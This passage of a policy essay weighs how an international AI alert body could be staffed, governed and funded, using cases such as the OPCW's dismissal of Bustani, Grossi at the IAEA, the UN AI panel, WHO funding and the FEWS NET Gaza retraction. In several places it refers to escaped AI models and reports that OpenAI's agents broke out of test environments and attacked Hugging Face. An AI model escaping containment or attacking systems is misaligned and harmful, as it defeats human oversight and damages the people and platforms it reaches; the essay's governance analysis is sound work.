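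The Charter puts competence first and geographical spread second, and in practice member states want both. The UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly*, a resolution of September 2025, repeated both demands. The UN also calculates a target range for how many of several thousand posts each country's nationals should hold. In this calculation, budget contributions carry 55% of the weight, membership (the same for every state) 40%, and population 5%. The United States currently owes 22% of the regular budget and China 20%, so each has a target of about 12% of these posts.

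An alert body that copied the formula would give the two rivals nearly equal shares of posts, which would be hard for either to attack. National shares also bring in people who can read the evidence from each country. But governments come to regard the posts as theirs, and an official who got the job through a government's backing may feel obliged to it. Tavadian prefers a detailed, transparent process for hiring on merit, because candidates then have no reason to ask their governments for help. He also wants culturally mixed teams and regular moves between duty stations, to weaken national identities. Hiring on merit conflicts with mixing teams when most qualified candidates come from two countries.

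*Who runs the international system?* (2019), by the economists Paul Novosad and Eric Werker, tested which national characteristics predicted a larger share of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat over about sixty years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted senior posts, even after the researchers controlled for the competence that the Charter requires. Countries tended to keep the positions they had. American influence declined over the period, yet Novosad and Werker judged that the Secretariat was still more pro-American than the world at large. They assumed that an official's nationality is a guide to the official's politics, which Hammarskjöld disputed.

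In *Control, soft information, and the politics of international organizations staffing* (2017), the political scientist Michal Parizek offered a second explanation for who gets hired. Powerful states want control, but secretariats also need "soft information", knowledge of a country that is hard to put into a document. Steffen Eckhard and Parizek later compared the strengths and weaknesses of local and international staff in carrying out policy on the ground. An alert body would benefit from hiring someone who knows how a Shenzhen laboratory deals with its ministry, even if Beijing gained no influence from the hire.

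Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) compared about fifty international organisations, using evaluations published by donor governments. Organisations with more freedom from states in their actual policy work performed better. Formal rules could not guarantee that freedom, which came more from alliances with outside partners, such as non-governmental organisations, and from work too technical for governments to supervise closely. The comparison covers a single point in time, so states may also have left organisations alone because they performed well. The ratings came from donors, mostly Western ones, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing or Moscow would rate the same bodies.

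These studies measure representation, likely influence and performance, but none includes governments' own accounts of whether they believed what a secretariat told them. Those measures may not predict trust. A state could have its full share of posts and still distrust an alert if the two or three officials who decided on it were its rival's nationals.

### Who can dismiss the head

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives its director-general a four-year term, renewable once. The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani took the post in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the member states reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. He could not serve a third term, so he did not have to seek re-election.

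In February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign. In the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, Bustani says that John Bolton, then an American under-secretary of state, came to his office and gave him 24 hours to resign. The American government complained of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale.

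Bustani had also been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. If Iraq had joined, his inspectors would have gone there while the American government was claiming that Iraq had a chemical arms programme. The Sun Journal reported that Bolton's office wrote a paper accusing Bustani of seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq. Bolton said in 2003 that Iraq was "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities, though recruiting new members was arguably part of the job.

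On 21 March the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion received 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, well short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, where, according to the Arms Control Association, two-thirds of the states voting for or against was enough. On 22 April the Conference removed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the 98 delegations counted had voted for removal, so he would have stayed in office under the Executive Council's rule.

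Money probably affected the vote. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and an OPCW official told the Arms Control Association that Washington had implied it might withhold the rest of its dues. Bob Rigg, an OPCW employee who resigned in protest, wrote that the organisation had almost no reserves and that its head audited states without the legal protection an auditor-general traditionally has.

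Bustani took his case to the ILO's Administrative Tribunal. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision, which no staff tribunal could review. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges replied that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political. They found that the Conference had met properly but had given "extremely vague" reasons. They reasoned that if member states could dismiss a head entirely at their discretion, officials would be open to pressure and political change. They allowed dismissal for grave misconduct, provided the head could first present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

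The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back. His deputy, the Australian John Gee, had stood in for him (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General*, 2002) until the members chose Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina in July 2002 (Gordon, *New OPCW Head Appointed*, 2002).

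A legal article, *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO*, credits the ruling with consolidating the autonomy of international organisations. That is fair as a matter of law, but the ruling seems to offer little protection to a head who is about to issue an unwelcome alert. The states that wanted Bustani gone succeeded within two months, and the OPCW paid the damages.

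A stronger rule would keep the head in office until an outside court had heard the case. Member states cannot dismiss the president of the European Central Bank, and only the EU's Court of Justice can force the president to retire, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. But the OPCW reasonably argued that lost confidence can itself endanger an organisation. Governments will ignore warnings from a head they no longer believe, and a court case might take a year. Having a deputy issue the alerts in the meantime would give the accusers most of what they wanted.

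### When the head wants another job

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has led the IAEA since 2019. He reports on Iran's nuclear programme and on Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies. Since Argentina nominated him for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, he has been reporting on matters of great interest to the five governments that can each veto his candidacy.

In its September 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked candidates with posts in the UN system to "consider suspending" their work during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, stepped aside from her post, but Grossi stayed in his. He told the news site PassBlue that he had considered the matter seriously, as the text required, and had to continue because of the nature of his responsibilities (*Grossi Holds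 On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss*, 2026).

A former senior UN official gave PassBlue an example of the worry. If something new happened at Zaporizhzhia and Grossi wanted to be firm, but the Russians told him to back off, he would know that they could veto his candidacy. An acting head would have less to lose. Jean Krasno, who chairs a campaign to elect a woman as Secretary-General, saw a similar problem in the American and Israeli war against Iran. Grossi would alienate many member states if he supported the war and could lose American backing if he opposed it.

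Sam Daws, who worked in the office of an earlier Secretary-General, was less troubled and called Grossi "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant". He also questioned whether the request covered the IAEA, which is only loosely attached to the UN, but later said it probably did. The critics described risks, but none identified an IAEA report that the campaign had altered. Iran accuses the agency of bias, but it was already doing so before Grossi became a candidate.

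Grossi's campaign has gone poorly. In the ninth straw poll, on 20 November, he had eight votes in favour, six against and one abstention, with two permanent members for him and three against, according to the Cyprus Mail. Ten days later he had seven in favour and eight against, again with three permanent members opposed. Grynspan led with eleven in favour and four against, but two permanent members opposed her.

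The ballots are secret. Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN*, from an Albanian outlet, cited media reports that China had reservations about Grossi's closeness to Washington, and said that Moscow thought he had exceeded his authority in Ukraine. Even if these accounts are right, the votes are a poor measure of trust in the IAEA, because members were choosing someone for a different job and some wanted a woman or had other favourites.

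A candidate who needs the support of five governments has a reason not to offend any of them. The most likely distortion is therefore silence or delay, which other states would find hard to detect. Limiting the head to a single term would not have prevented this conflict of interest, because Grossi was seeking the top post at another organisation. An alert body could bar its head from seeking any post that member states fill, both in office and for a few years afterwards, though some able people would refuse the job on those terms. A milder rule would hand responsibility for alerts and sensitive reports to the deputy on the day the head is nominated for another post. Grossi's argument for continuity is strongest during a war, but an organisation should be able to manage without one person for a few months.

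### Staffing an AI alert body

An AI alert body would have to recruit from a small pool. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most advanced models. Much of what an analyst needs to know about how those models fail is known mainly to the companies' employees. Company employees already sit on the UN's scientific panel on AI. Three kinds of rule could limit the conflicts of interest in an office that issues alerts.

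The body could cap any one country at, say, 15% of the analysts and any one company's former employees at 10%. With 40 analysts, that means at most six Americans, six Chinese and four people from any one company. The caps would keep either rival from dominating, and outsiders could easily check them. But they would also leave posts empty or filled by weaker candidates. Citizenship is a crude guide to a person's ties, since many researchers at American laboratories grew up in China. The company cap may be more useful, because former employees may have friends at the firm, shares in it and a reputation tied to it.

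A two-year cooling-off period between leaving a laboratory and working on alerts would loosen staff's ties to their former employers. But new hires would have missed several generations of models, and few people would spend two years idle for a public salary. Requiring new staff to sell their shares in AI companies on arrival would sacrifice less expertise. A cooling-off period matters more when staff leave, because an analyst who hopes to join a laboratory next year has a reason to go easy on it now. A one-year ban on joining any company the analyst has assessed would help, but it would cover most of the good employers in the field, so the body would probably have to pay people during the ban.

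Analysts could recuse themselves from any alert that concerned a former employer. This would exclude the people who know the escaped model best from the decision, but they could still answer colleagues' written questions, with the answers kept on file.

Extending recusal to nationality would backfire. If American analysts stepped aside from every case about an American model while the Chinese analysts stayed, the American government would receive a warning written partly by Chinese analysts and by no Americans. Removing both groups would treat the rivals equally, but it could remove twelve of the office's 40 people, probably including many of the most knowledgeable. It would be better to base recusal on employment and money, and to have an American and a Chinese analyst both work on each serious case, with neither able to block the result.

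## Deciding which states and experts have a say

Even a well-chosen staff answers to a governing body. Depending on who sits on it and how many votes a decision needs, member states may be able to block an alert, delay it, or slant its wording or emphasis. For this body, founders can choose an assembly of all states, a small board with reserved seats, a council whose leading members hold vetoes, or a panel of experts whom governments appoint but do not instruct.

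### Assemblies, boards, councils and panels

An assembly of all states is the easiest to defend, because even governments that lose a vote had an equal say, and no single state can block an alert. But an assembly that meets once a year, like WHO's, cannot vote on emergencies as they happen. Its members influence alerts only indirectly, by choosing the head and setting the budget and rules. Large voting blocs have the most influence of this kind. The Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, has 134 members, enough for a two-thirds majority, and usually speaks jointly with China. The US government would probably have that in mind before it read any alert. Not every "universal" body is complete, either, since Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has no seat at WHO.

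The IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors favors countries with nuclear expertise. Each year the outgoing Board designates thirteen members, usually the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology and the leading country of each region not represented among those ten. The agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The United States and China therefore always have seats, but neither has a veto, and most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. The Board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards obligations, as in its 2025 vote on Iran, so a majority could also decline to find a violation. A similar board for AI would include the two governments best able to stop an escaped model, but they would also have the strongest interest in softening an alert about their own companies.

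On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese representatives took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Such objections would not prevent the Council from discussing an AI emergency, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions such as whether to hold a meeting. A permanent member could still veto a resolution that issued a warning.

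The choice of speakers can also influence a meeting. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complained that, apart from member states' representatives, the Council heard from the heads of AI companies and only one outsider, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No women or civil society representatives spoke.

If governments appoint experts and then leave them alone, no state can vote down a warning. Anyone who wants to influence a warning has to do so when governments choose the experts, or through the people who employ and assist them.

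| Design | Who could block an alert | Who could delay it | Who could colour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of all states | A majority | States that prolong the debate, or a calendar with long gaps | The largest voting bloc |
| Board with reserved seats | A majority of the votes cast | Members that ask for more evidence | Permanently seated states, which help draft every decision |
| Council with vetoes | Any one veto holder | Any one veto holder, by threatening to use it | The state that chairs the meeting and invites speakers |
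| Uninstructed expert panel | No government, though one expert might if the panel needs consensus | The panel itself, through slow drafting | Whoever selects the experts, employs them or runs their secretariat |

### The UN's panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one such panel. Its founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives its forty members three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* explains that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU),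 UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended forty of them to the General Assembly.

The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's proposed members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the annual UN dialogue on AI a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, she also said that Washington would not cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and complained that the selection had not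 been transparent. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China.

A more transparent selection process would answer one of these complaints, but no choice of members would satisfy a government that thinks the UN should not have such a panel. Ukraine, by contrast, supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said helped run a state-owned bank. He was a managing director at Sberbank. The Assembly voted on the forty names as a single list, so Ukraine could not oppose him without also opposing the other 39, and it abstained. An alert body might want to copy the single-list vote. If states voted on each expert separately, a large bloc could remove anyone it disliked, and experts who hoped for reappointment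 would have reason to avoid displeasing it.

On 3 March 2026 the members elected Bengio, who is Canadian, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. It makes no similar provision for the United States and China, which have two members each.

The nationality limit does not cover members' employers. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists four people whose main jobs are at American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. They are Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. Including universities, at least eleven of the forty members work for an American employer, though the UN lists only two as American. The Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. An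 official in Beijing who looked at employers could reasonably see an American tilt that the nationalities don't show. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI, whose agents carried out the best-known AI attack of the year, so the panel has industry ties but little inside knowledge of the model that most needs explaining.

Governments agreed that the UN's AI panel should be independent of large technology companies but disagreed about how independent it should be from governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. He says richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. His account may favour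 his own side, but the UN's records show the same difference in emphasis. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77 spoke about sovereignty and the inclusion of developing countries, while the European Union stressed scientific independence (the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

Most leading AI researchers work in a few rich countries or in China, so a panel chosen purely on expertise would over-represent those countries. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on an earlier UN agreement on digital cooperation, told the podcast host Goldberg that developing countries had suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them the technology. If an alert led governments to restrict access to a model, developing countries might see this as confirming their suspicion, and they would want to know who from their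 part of the world had checked the evidence.

Governments could agree on little else, so they left the panel's working rules out of the resolution, and the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write them. Britain urged the members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. In July, after the panel had issued its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues still could not find a method for cases without consensus (*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, 2026). The panel had said only that "no member endorses every point". That is tolerable in a survey of research, but before the panel could issue alerts, governments would need to know whether one reluctant member could hold up a warning.

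The panel's staff could also influence its work. Oweke writes that member states did not want to give the secretariat role to the UN's digital office and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. These three bodies also reviewed the applicants, so they now support the people they helped to choose. The UN states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work because the digital office has its own policy aims.

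The UN calls the panel an "early-warning system", but its record so far suggests slower warnings. In September 2026 it published a brief on AI agents that described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and, in July, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it might be unable to address the question that would worry rivals most, whether a government had sent the agents on purpose. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", but according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, the brief urged governments to introduce safeguards without waiting for researchers to explain exactly how such incidents happen. A hostile government could call that a policy recommendation.

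### Letting governments approve the text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. They help choose its questions, comment on drafts and approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the full reports and are responsible for the evidence. Tucker and colleagues call the approval process the IPCC's most serious independence problem. In Berlin in 2014, for example, governments removed graphs from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the analysis stayed in the full report.

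In return, a government that has approved every sentence cannot easily disown the result. The UN's AI panel has no such protection, so the United States can reject its findings without contradicting anything it has signed. But an IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. If an alert needed the same consensus, the developer's home government could keep negotiating until the emergency was over. Line-by-line approval would work better for the alert criteria, which governments could agree on in advance. To reject an alert, a government that had accepted the criteria would then have to dispute the facts.

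Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested an intermediate design while the UN was still negotiating. A council of 40 states would sit above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. The experts' text would stand by default. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the words would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes, so 14 states could protect the experts' wording. The council would also have to approve the whole report by two-thirds, so 14 states could prevent its adoption.

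That may be worth accepting in an annual report to gain political support. An alert body could keep the default and the footnotes but drop the final approval. The developer's home government could then attach its objection to the alert, and other governments could see whether it gave reasons.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, gives states even less control. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* also gives the chair the final say on who writes the report. Bengio is the chair and also co-chairs the UN panel, so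 a government that received the same warning from both groups should not treat one as independent confirmation of the other, even if his views are sound.

### The cost of absence

A state that stays out of a body cannot block its alerts, but it can dismiss them more easily. The September call for control of frontier AI proposed an institution to "convene states", but the governments it would most need to convene did not sign. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed Britain, France, Japan and India among the non-signatories, besides the United States and China. Not all were hostile to the idea. France convened the Security Council on the subject two days later, and Britain's prime minister said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. Still, the signatories have little direct authority over the American and Chinese laboratories that worry them.

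China had already started its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters there. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, though it is outside the UN. Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela joined as founders, with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

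The Shanghai organisation's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a communications group of former Soviet states. For now, it is not a rival alert body. China also remains engaged with the UN. It voted for the UN panel, and Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai. Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the September call. The United States, by contrast, has stayed out of both and voted against the UN panel.

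The camps could still issue rival alerts if each later gave its own body the power to warn. Suppose American allies and the Shanghai organisation each had an alert office, and an American model escaped. Washington might regard the allied office as friendly and the Shanghai office as hostile, with the detection and false-alarm rates in the earlier example. If the offices judged independently, both would warn in 45% of real emergencies. In another 45%, only the Shanghai office would warn, and Washington's estimate of the chance of an emergency would rise from 5% to 7%, below the 20% at which it would act.

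At that threshold, Washington would act exactly when the allied office warned, so the Shanghai office would never change its decision. Washington would be no better off than with the allied office alone, and worse off than with one neutral office. Beijing could have the same problem with a Chinese model. The rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact size. Two partisan offices are very persuasive when they agree, but in this example they disagree in half of all real emergencies. A country that belonged to both would have to decide which one to believe while the agents were still spreading.

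### Sharing control between rival blocs

One way to keep rivals in a single body is to give their blocs equal numbers of seats, so that neither can outvote the other. This would partly answer the American worry about authoritarian influence and China's likely worry about a Western majority. The Ten-Nation Committee on Disarmament had five Western and five Eastern members when it met in 1960, but the Eastern delegations walked out after a few months. Its successor added eight non-aligned countries.

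The walkout had more to do with the quarrel over disarmament than with the seating, but equal seats gave the committee no way to settle that quarrel. Equal seating also requires someone to sort states into blocs. Germany and Japan voted with China in February, and Kazakhstan would be hard to place. Developing countries that mainly want access to AI might refuse to join either side. Equal seats may work better for a group that reviews an alert afterwards, because a tie would do less harm there.

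A stricter rule would require a majority from each bloc to issue an alert. Nobody could plausibly call such an alert the other side's propaganda, but the rule would give each bloc a veto, much as Khrushchev's plan for three heads would have. If the blocs voted as the friendly and hostile offices would, the body would warn in only 45% of real emergencies. A government that heard only the final result would face an expected loss of about $326 million, slightly more than if it listened only to the friendly office.

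The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a milder version. Its council divides members into chambers by economic interest. When consensus fails, an important decision passes with two-thirds of the votes unless a majority in any chamber votes against it, so a chamber cannot block a decision by abstaining. An alert body could go further and withdraw an alert the secretariat has issued only if a majority in each bloc agrees. The developer's home bloc then could not withdraw the alert alone. But a rival bloc that welcomed the damage from a false alarm could keep it in force, so alerts should expire after a fixed time unless the secretariat renews them.

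The secretariat or panel could also publish its findings before governments vote. States could still refuse to act, but they could not quietly change the assessment, and outsiders could compare it with whatever the governing body adopted. Morse and colleagues proposed this for their working groups, whose reports would appear as preliminary drafts before the senior experts reviewed them. For an alert, early publication would also save the time governments spend negotiating a text.

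Publishing first is probably the best of the three options for a fast emergency, because it removes the chance to block a finding without requiring anyone to define a bloc. But an early finding is more likely to be wrong, and a later correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the mistake. Details of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat the attack, so the public version might have to omit much of the proof. Governments that know they will not see the text first may also share less with the secretariat, which could leave it free to publish but without the evidence to reach a finding.

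## Paying for the body

A government that lacks the votes to block an alert may still be able to stop paying the people who write it. It can also fund more of the body's work than any other government, which may worry its rivals just as much. The founding states can limit both kinds of influence by deciding how much members must pay and what conditions donors may attach to extra contributions.

### Dues, gifts and conditions

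An assessed contribution is a membership fee that a state owes under an agreed scale, based mainly on the size of its economy. The governing body sets the total and decides how to spend it. A voluntary contribution is a gift that the donor can reduce or end when it likes. It is earmarked if the donor ties it to a purpose. Soft earmarking is for a broad programme, such as AI security, and tight earmarking is for a particular project.

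Any large contributor can threaten, openly or implicitly, to withdraw funding. Compulsory dues give only partial protection, because no court will collect them from a major power. In 2002, while Washington was trying to remove José Bustani as head of the OPCW, it reportedly hinted that it might withhold compulsory dues from the organization.

Earmarking influences alerts by shaping what the secretariat monitors. If an American donor pays for ten analysts to study Chinese AI models, and no donor pays for similar work on American ones, every alert could be accurate, yet most would concern China. The secretariat could miss a danger in an American model without anyone suppressing a warning, because no one would be studying those models.

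A gift can also do harm without influencing any decision, if a rival sees the donor's name in the accounts and assumes that the donor got something for it. This kind of harm is much easier to show than actual influence, because accusations and polls are public, while a donor's effect on a decision usually has to be inferred from timing unless somebody admits to it.

### How WHO is funded

In 2020–21, assessed contributions made up only 16% of WHO's approved budget (WHO, 2025). Most of the rest was voluntary, and donors had earmarked much of it. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the former Liberian president who co-chaired an independent review of the response to COVID-19, complained that member states relied on WHO but had "kept it underpowered and under-resourced" (Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*).

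In May 2022 WHO's member states agreed to raise assessed contributions gradually to 50% of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest (PAHO, *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*, 2022). The core budget excludes some of WHO's spending, such as emergency operations, so the increase is smaller as a share of total spending. Members raised their contributions by 20% for 2024–25 and approved another 20% increase in May 2025. The second increase was worth roughly $180 million over two years (Chakamba, *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*, 2025).

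By then the United States had announced that it was leaving, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its alleged lack of independence from member states (CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026)). The United States had provided around 18% of WHO's funding, according to The Jerusalem Post. WHO reduced its planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, halved its management team and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. Eighteen percent of $5.3 billion is about $950 million, so the American exit could account for most of the budget cut, though other governments were also reducing aid. In September 2026 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that WHO was in crisis and ruled out a new wave of cuts, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

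The US withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, with American dues unpaid. *US withdraws from the World Health Organisation* (Rigby and Farge, 2026) puts the debt at $260 million. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* gives $278 million, covering 2024 and 2025, and reports WHO's view that the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays. The State Department said it would not pay. UN members also owed a record $1.57 billion to the UN's regular budget at the end of 2025, and the UN began 2026 with no liquidity reserves (Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*). Raising the assessed share makes income fairer and easier to plan, but it does not guarantee that members will pay.

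In May 2025, China pledged $500 million to WHO over five years. Caixin's *$500 Million Pledge Makes China Top WHO Donor After U.S. Withdrawal* (2025) described the pledge as making China the largest state donor, and Axios' *China looks to grow its influence over WHO* (2025) interpreted it as an attempt to fill the vacuum left by the United States. But the pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what WHO cut from its annual spending. The Chinese mission in Geneva said the sum included an increase in China's assessed contribution (Bernama's *CHINA PLEDGES US$500M TO WORLD HEALTH ORGANISATION OVER NEXT 5 YEARS* (2025)), so China would have owed part of it anyway.

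The pledge is evidence of a possible motive, and I know of no WHO decision that anyone has traced to it.

The American withdrawal made WHO more dependent on Chinese money, so a government that already suspected WHO of favouring Beijing now has a better argument.

### The charge over the 2009 influenza alert

In June 2009 WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza (swine flu). Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. The disease turned out milder than many experts had feared. A year later Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal BMJ (*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, 2010) that experts who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had done paid work for companies that made them. WHO had not published those ties. It had also kept secret the names of the emergency committee members who advised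 its director-general during the pandemic.

In 2011, a review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. It also noted that WHO had waited to declare the 2009 flu pandemic until sustained spread outside the Americas was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to sell vaccine quickly. But the committee criticised WHO for keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, for its weak procedures on conflicts of interest and for its confusing public definition of a pandemic.

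WHO had appointed the reviewers, and interviews and files would not reveal a bias that the experts did not notice. Still, the committee had access to confidential documents, and its critics pointed to payments and timing but did not identify an altered decision. The case is therefore good evidence that industry ties can damage a reputation, but weak evidence that they changed an alert. Because the payments went to advisers, funding WHO entirely from dues would not have prevented the accusation. Publishing the advisers' names and interests at the time might have prevented it, and WHO now publishes both.

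Suspicion about funding can stop a government from acting on alerts, even if the suspicion is wrong. If a government comes to think that industry money has doubled the false-alarm rate of the neutral body in the earlier example, an alert raises its estimate of the probability of an emergency to only 32%, instead of 49%. A government that needs to be 40% sure would then stop acting on the alerts.

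### A donor that asked for a retraction

The evidence of a donor changing an alert is firmer in famine forecasting. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in the 1980s to provide independent assessments of hunger, and funded it. On 23 December 2024 FEWS NET warned of imminent famine in northern Gaza under what it called Israel's "near-total blockade". The American ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, publicly called the report irresponsible the next day. Hours later FEWS NET removed the report from its website, according to Jewish Insider (2024).

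*Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Knickmeyer, 2024) reports that USAID confirmed it had asked for the retraction. Its argument was technical. Between 65,000 and 75,000 people had been living in the area, and nobody knew how many had fled in recent weeks. USAID had seen the report before publication and asked FEWS NET to explain how this uncertainty affected the forecast. It complained that FEWS NET had published without resolving the problem.

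FEWS NET had at least partly addressed this point, saying its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 people remained. It forecast between two and 15 deaths a day at some point from January to March. The international famine threshold is two deaths a day per 10,000 people, so those figures correspond to populations of 10,000 and 75,000. By FEWS NET's reasoning, the disputed population count changed the number of deaths but not the finding. The count still mattered because a smaller population would have had more food per person.

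Scott Paul of the charity Oxfam America took no position on the data but accused Lew of using his political power to undermine an expert agency. USAID would have done better to publish its objections beside the alert and let readers judge the argument about population, instead of deciding it as the donor.

FEWS NET expected to release the alert again in January 2025, according to Lincoln Daily News' *The US says it pushed retraction of a famine warning*. FEWS NET's *Gaza* page lists no alert between 12 November 2024 and 22 August 2025. But the new Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and suspended the whole service for about six months, so the dispute may not explain the gap.

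The suspension was a blunter use of the same dependence on the funder. In August 2026 aid workers noticed that FEWS NET had stopped updating its reports on Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan, three countries to which the United States had cut aid. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) quoted the State Department's explanation that coverage had always varied with need, "policy priorities", access and cost. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now leads Refugees International, thought the administration did not want its own system to document the damage from its cuts. That motive is his inference, but nobody disputes that the funder could stop the monitoring of a country. After protests, the department said that reporting would resume in September.

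Suppose a donor to an AI alert body could have half the alerts about its own companies withdrawn, true and false alike. For those companies, the body's detection rate would fall from 90% to 45% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 2.5%. The remaining alerts would be as convincing as before, but the chance of an emergency when there was no alert would rise from 0.6% to 2.9%.

### What research on earmarking has found

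Unlike FEWS NET, which had a single funder, most international bodies have many. The political scientist Erin Graham argued in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules help determine who governs an organisation. Members who pay dues into a common budget decide together how to spend it. If donors can earmark their contributions, each in effect makes a contract with the secretariat, and the votes of the full membership matter less. Her argument implies that a state could lose every vote in an alert body's assembly and still shape the body's work by paying for the parts it wanted.

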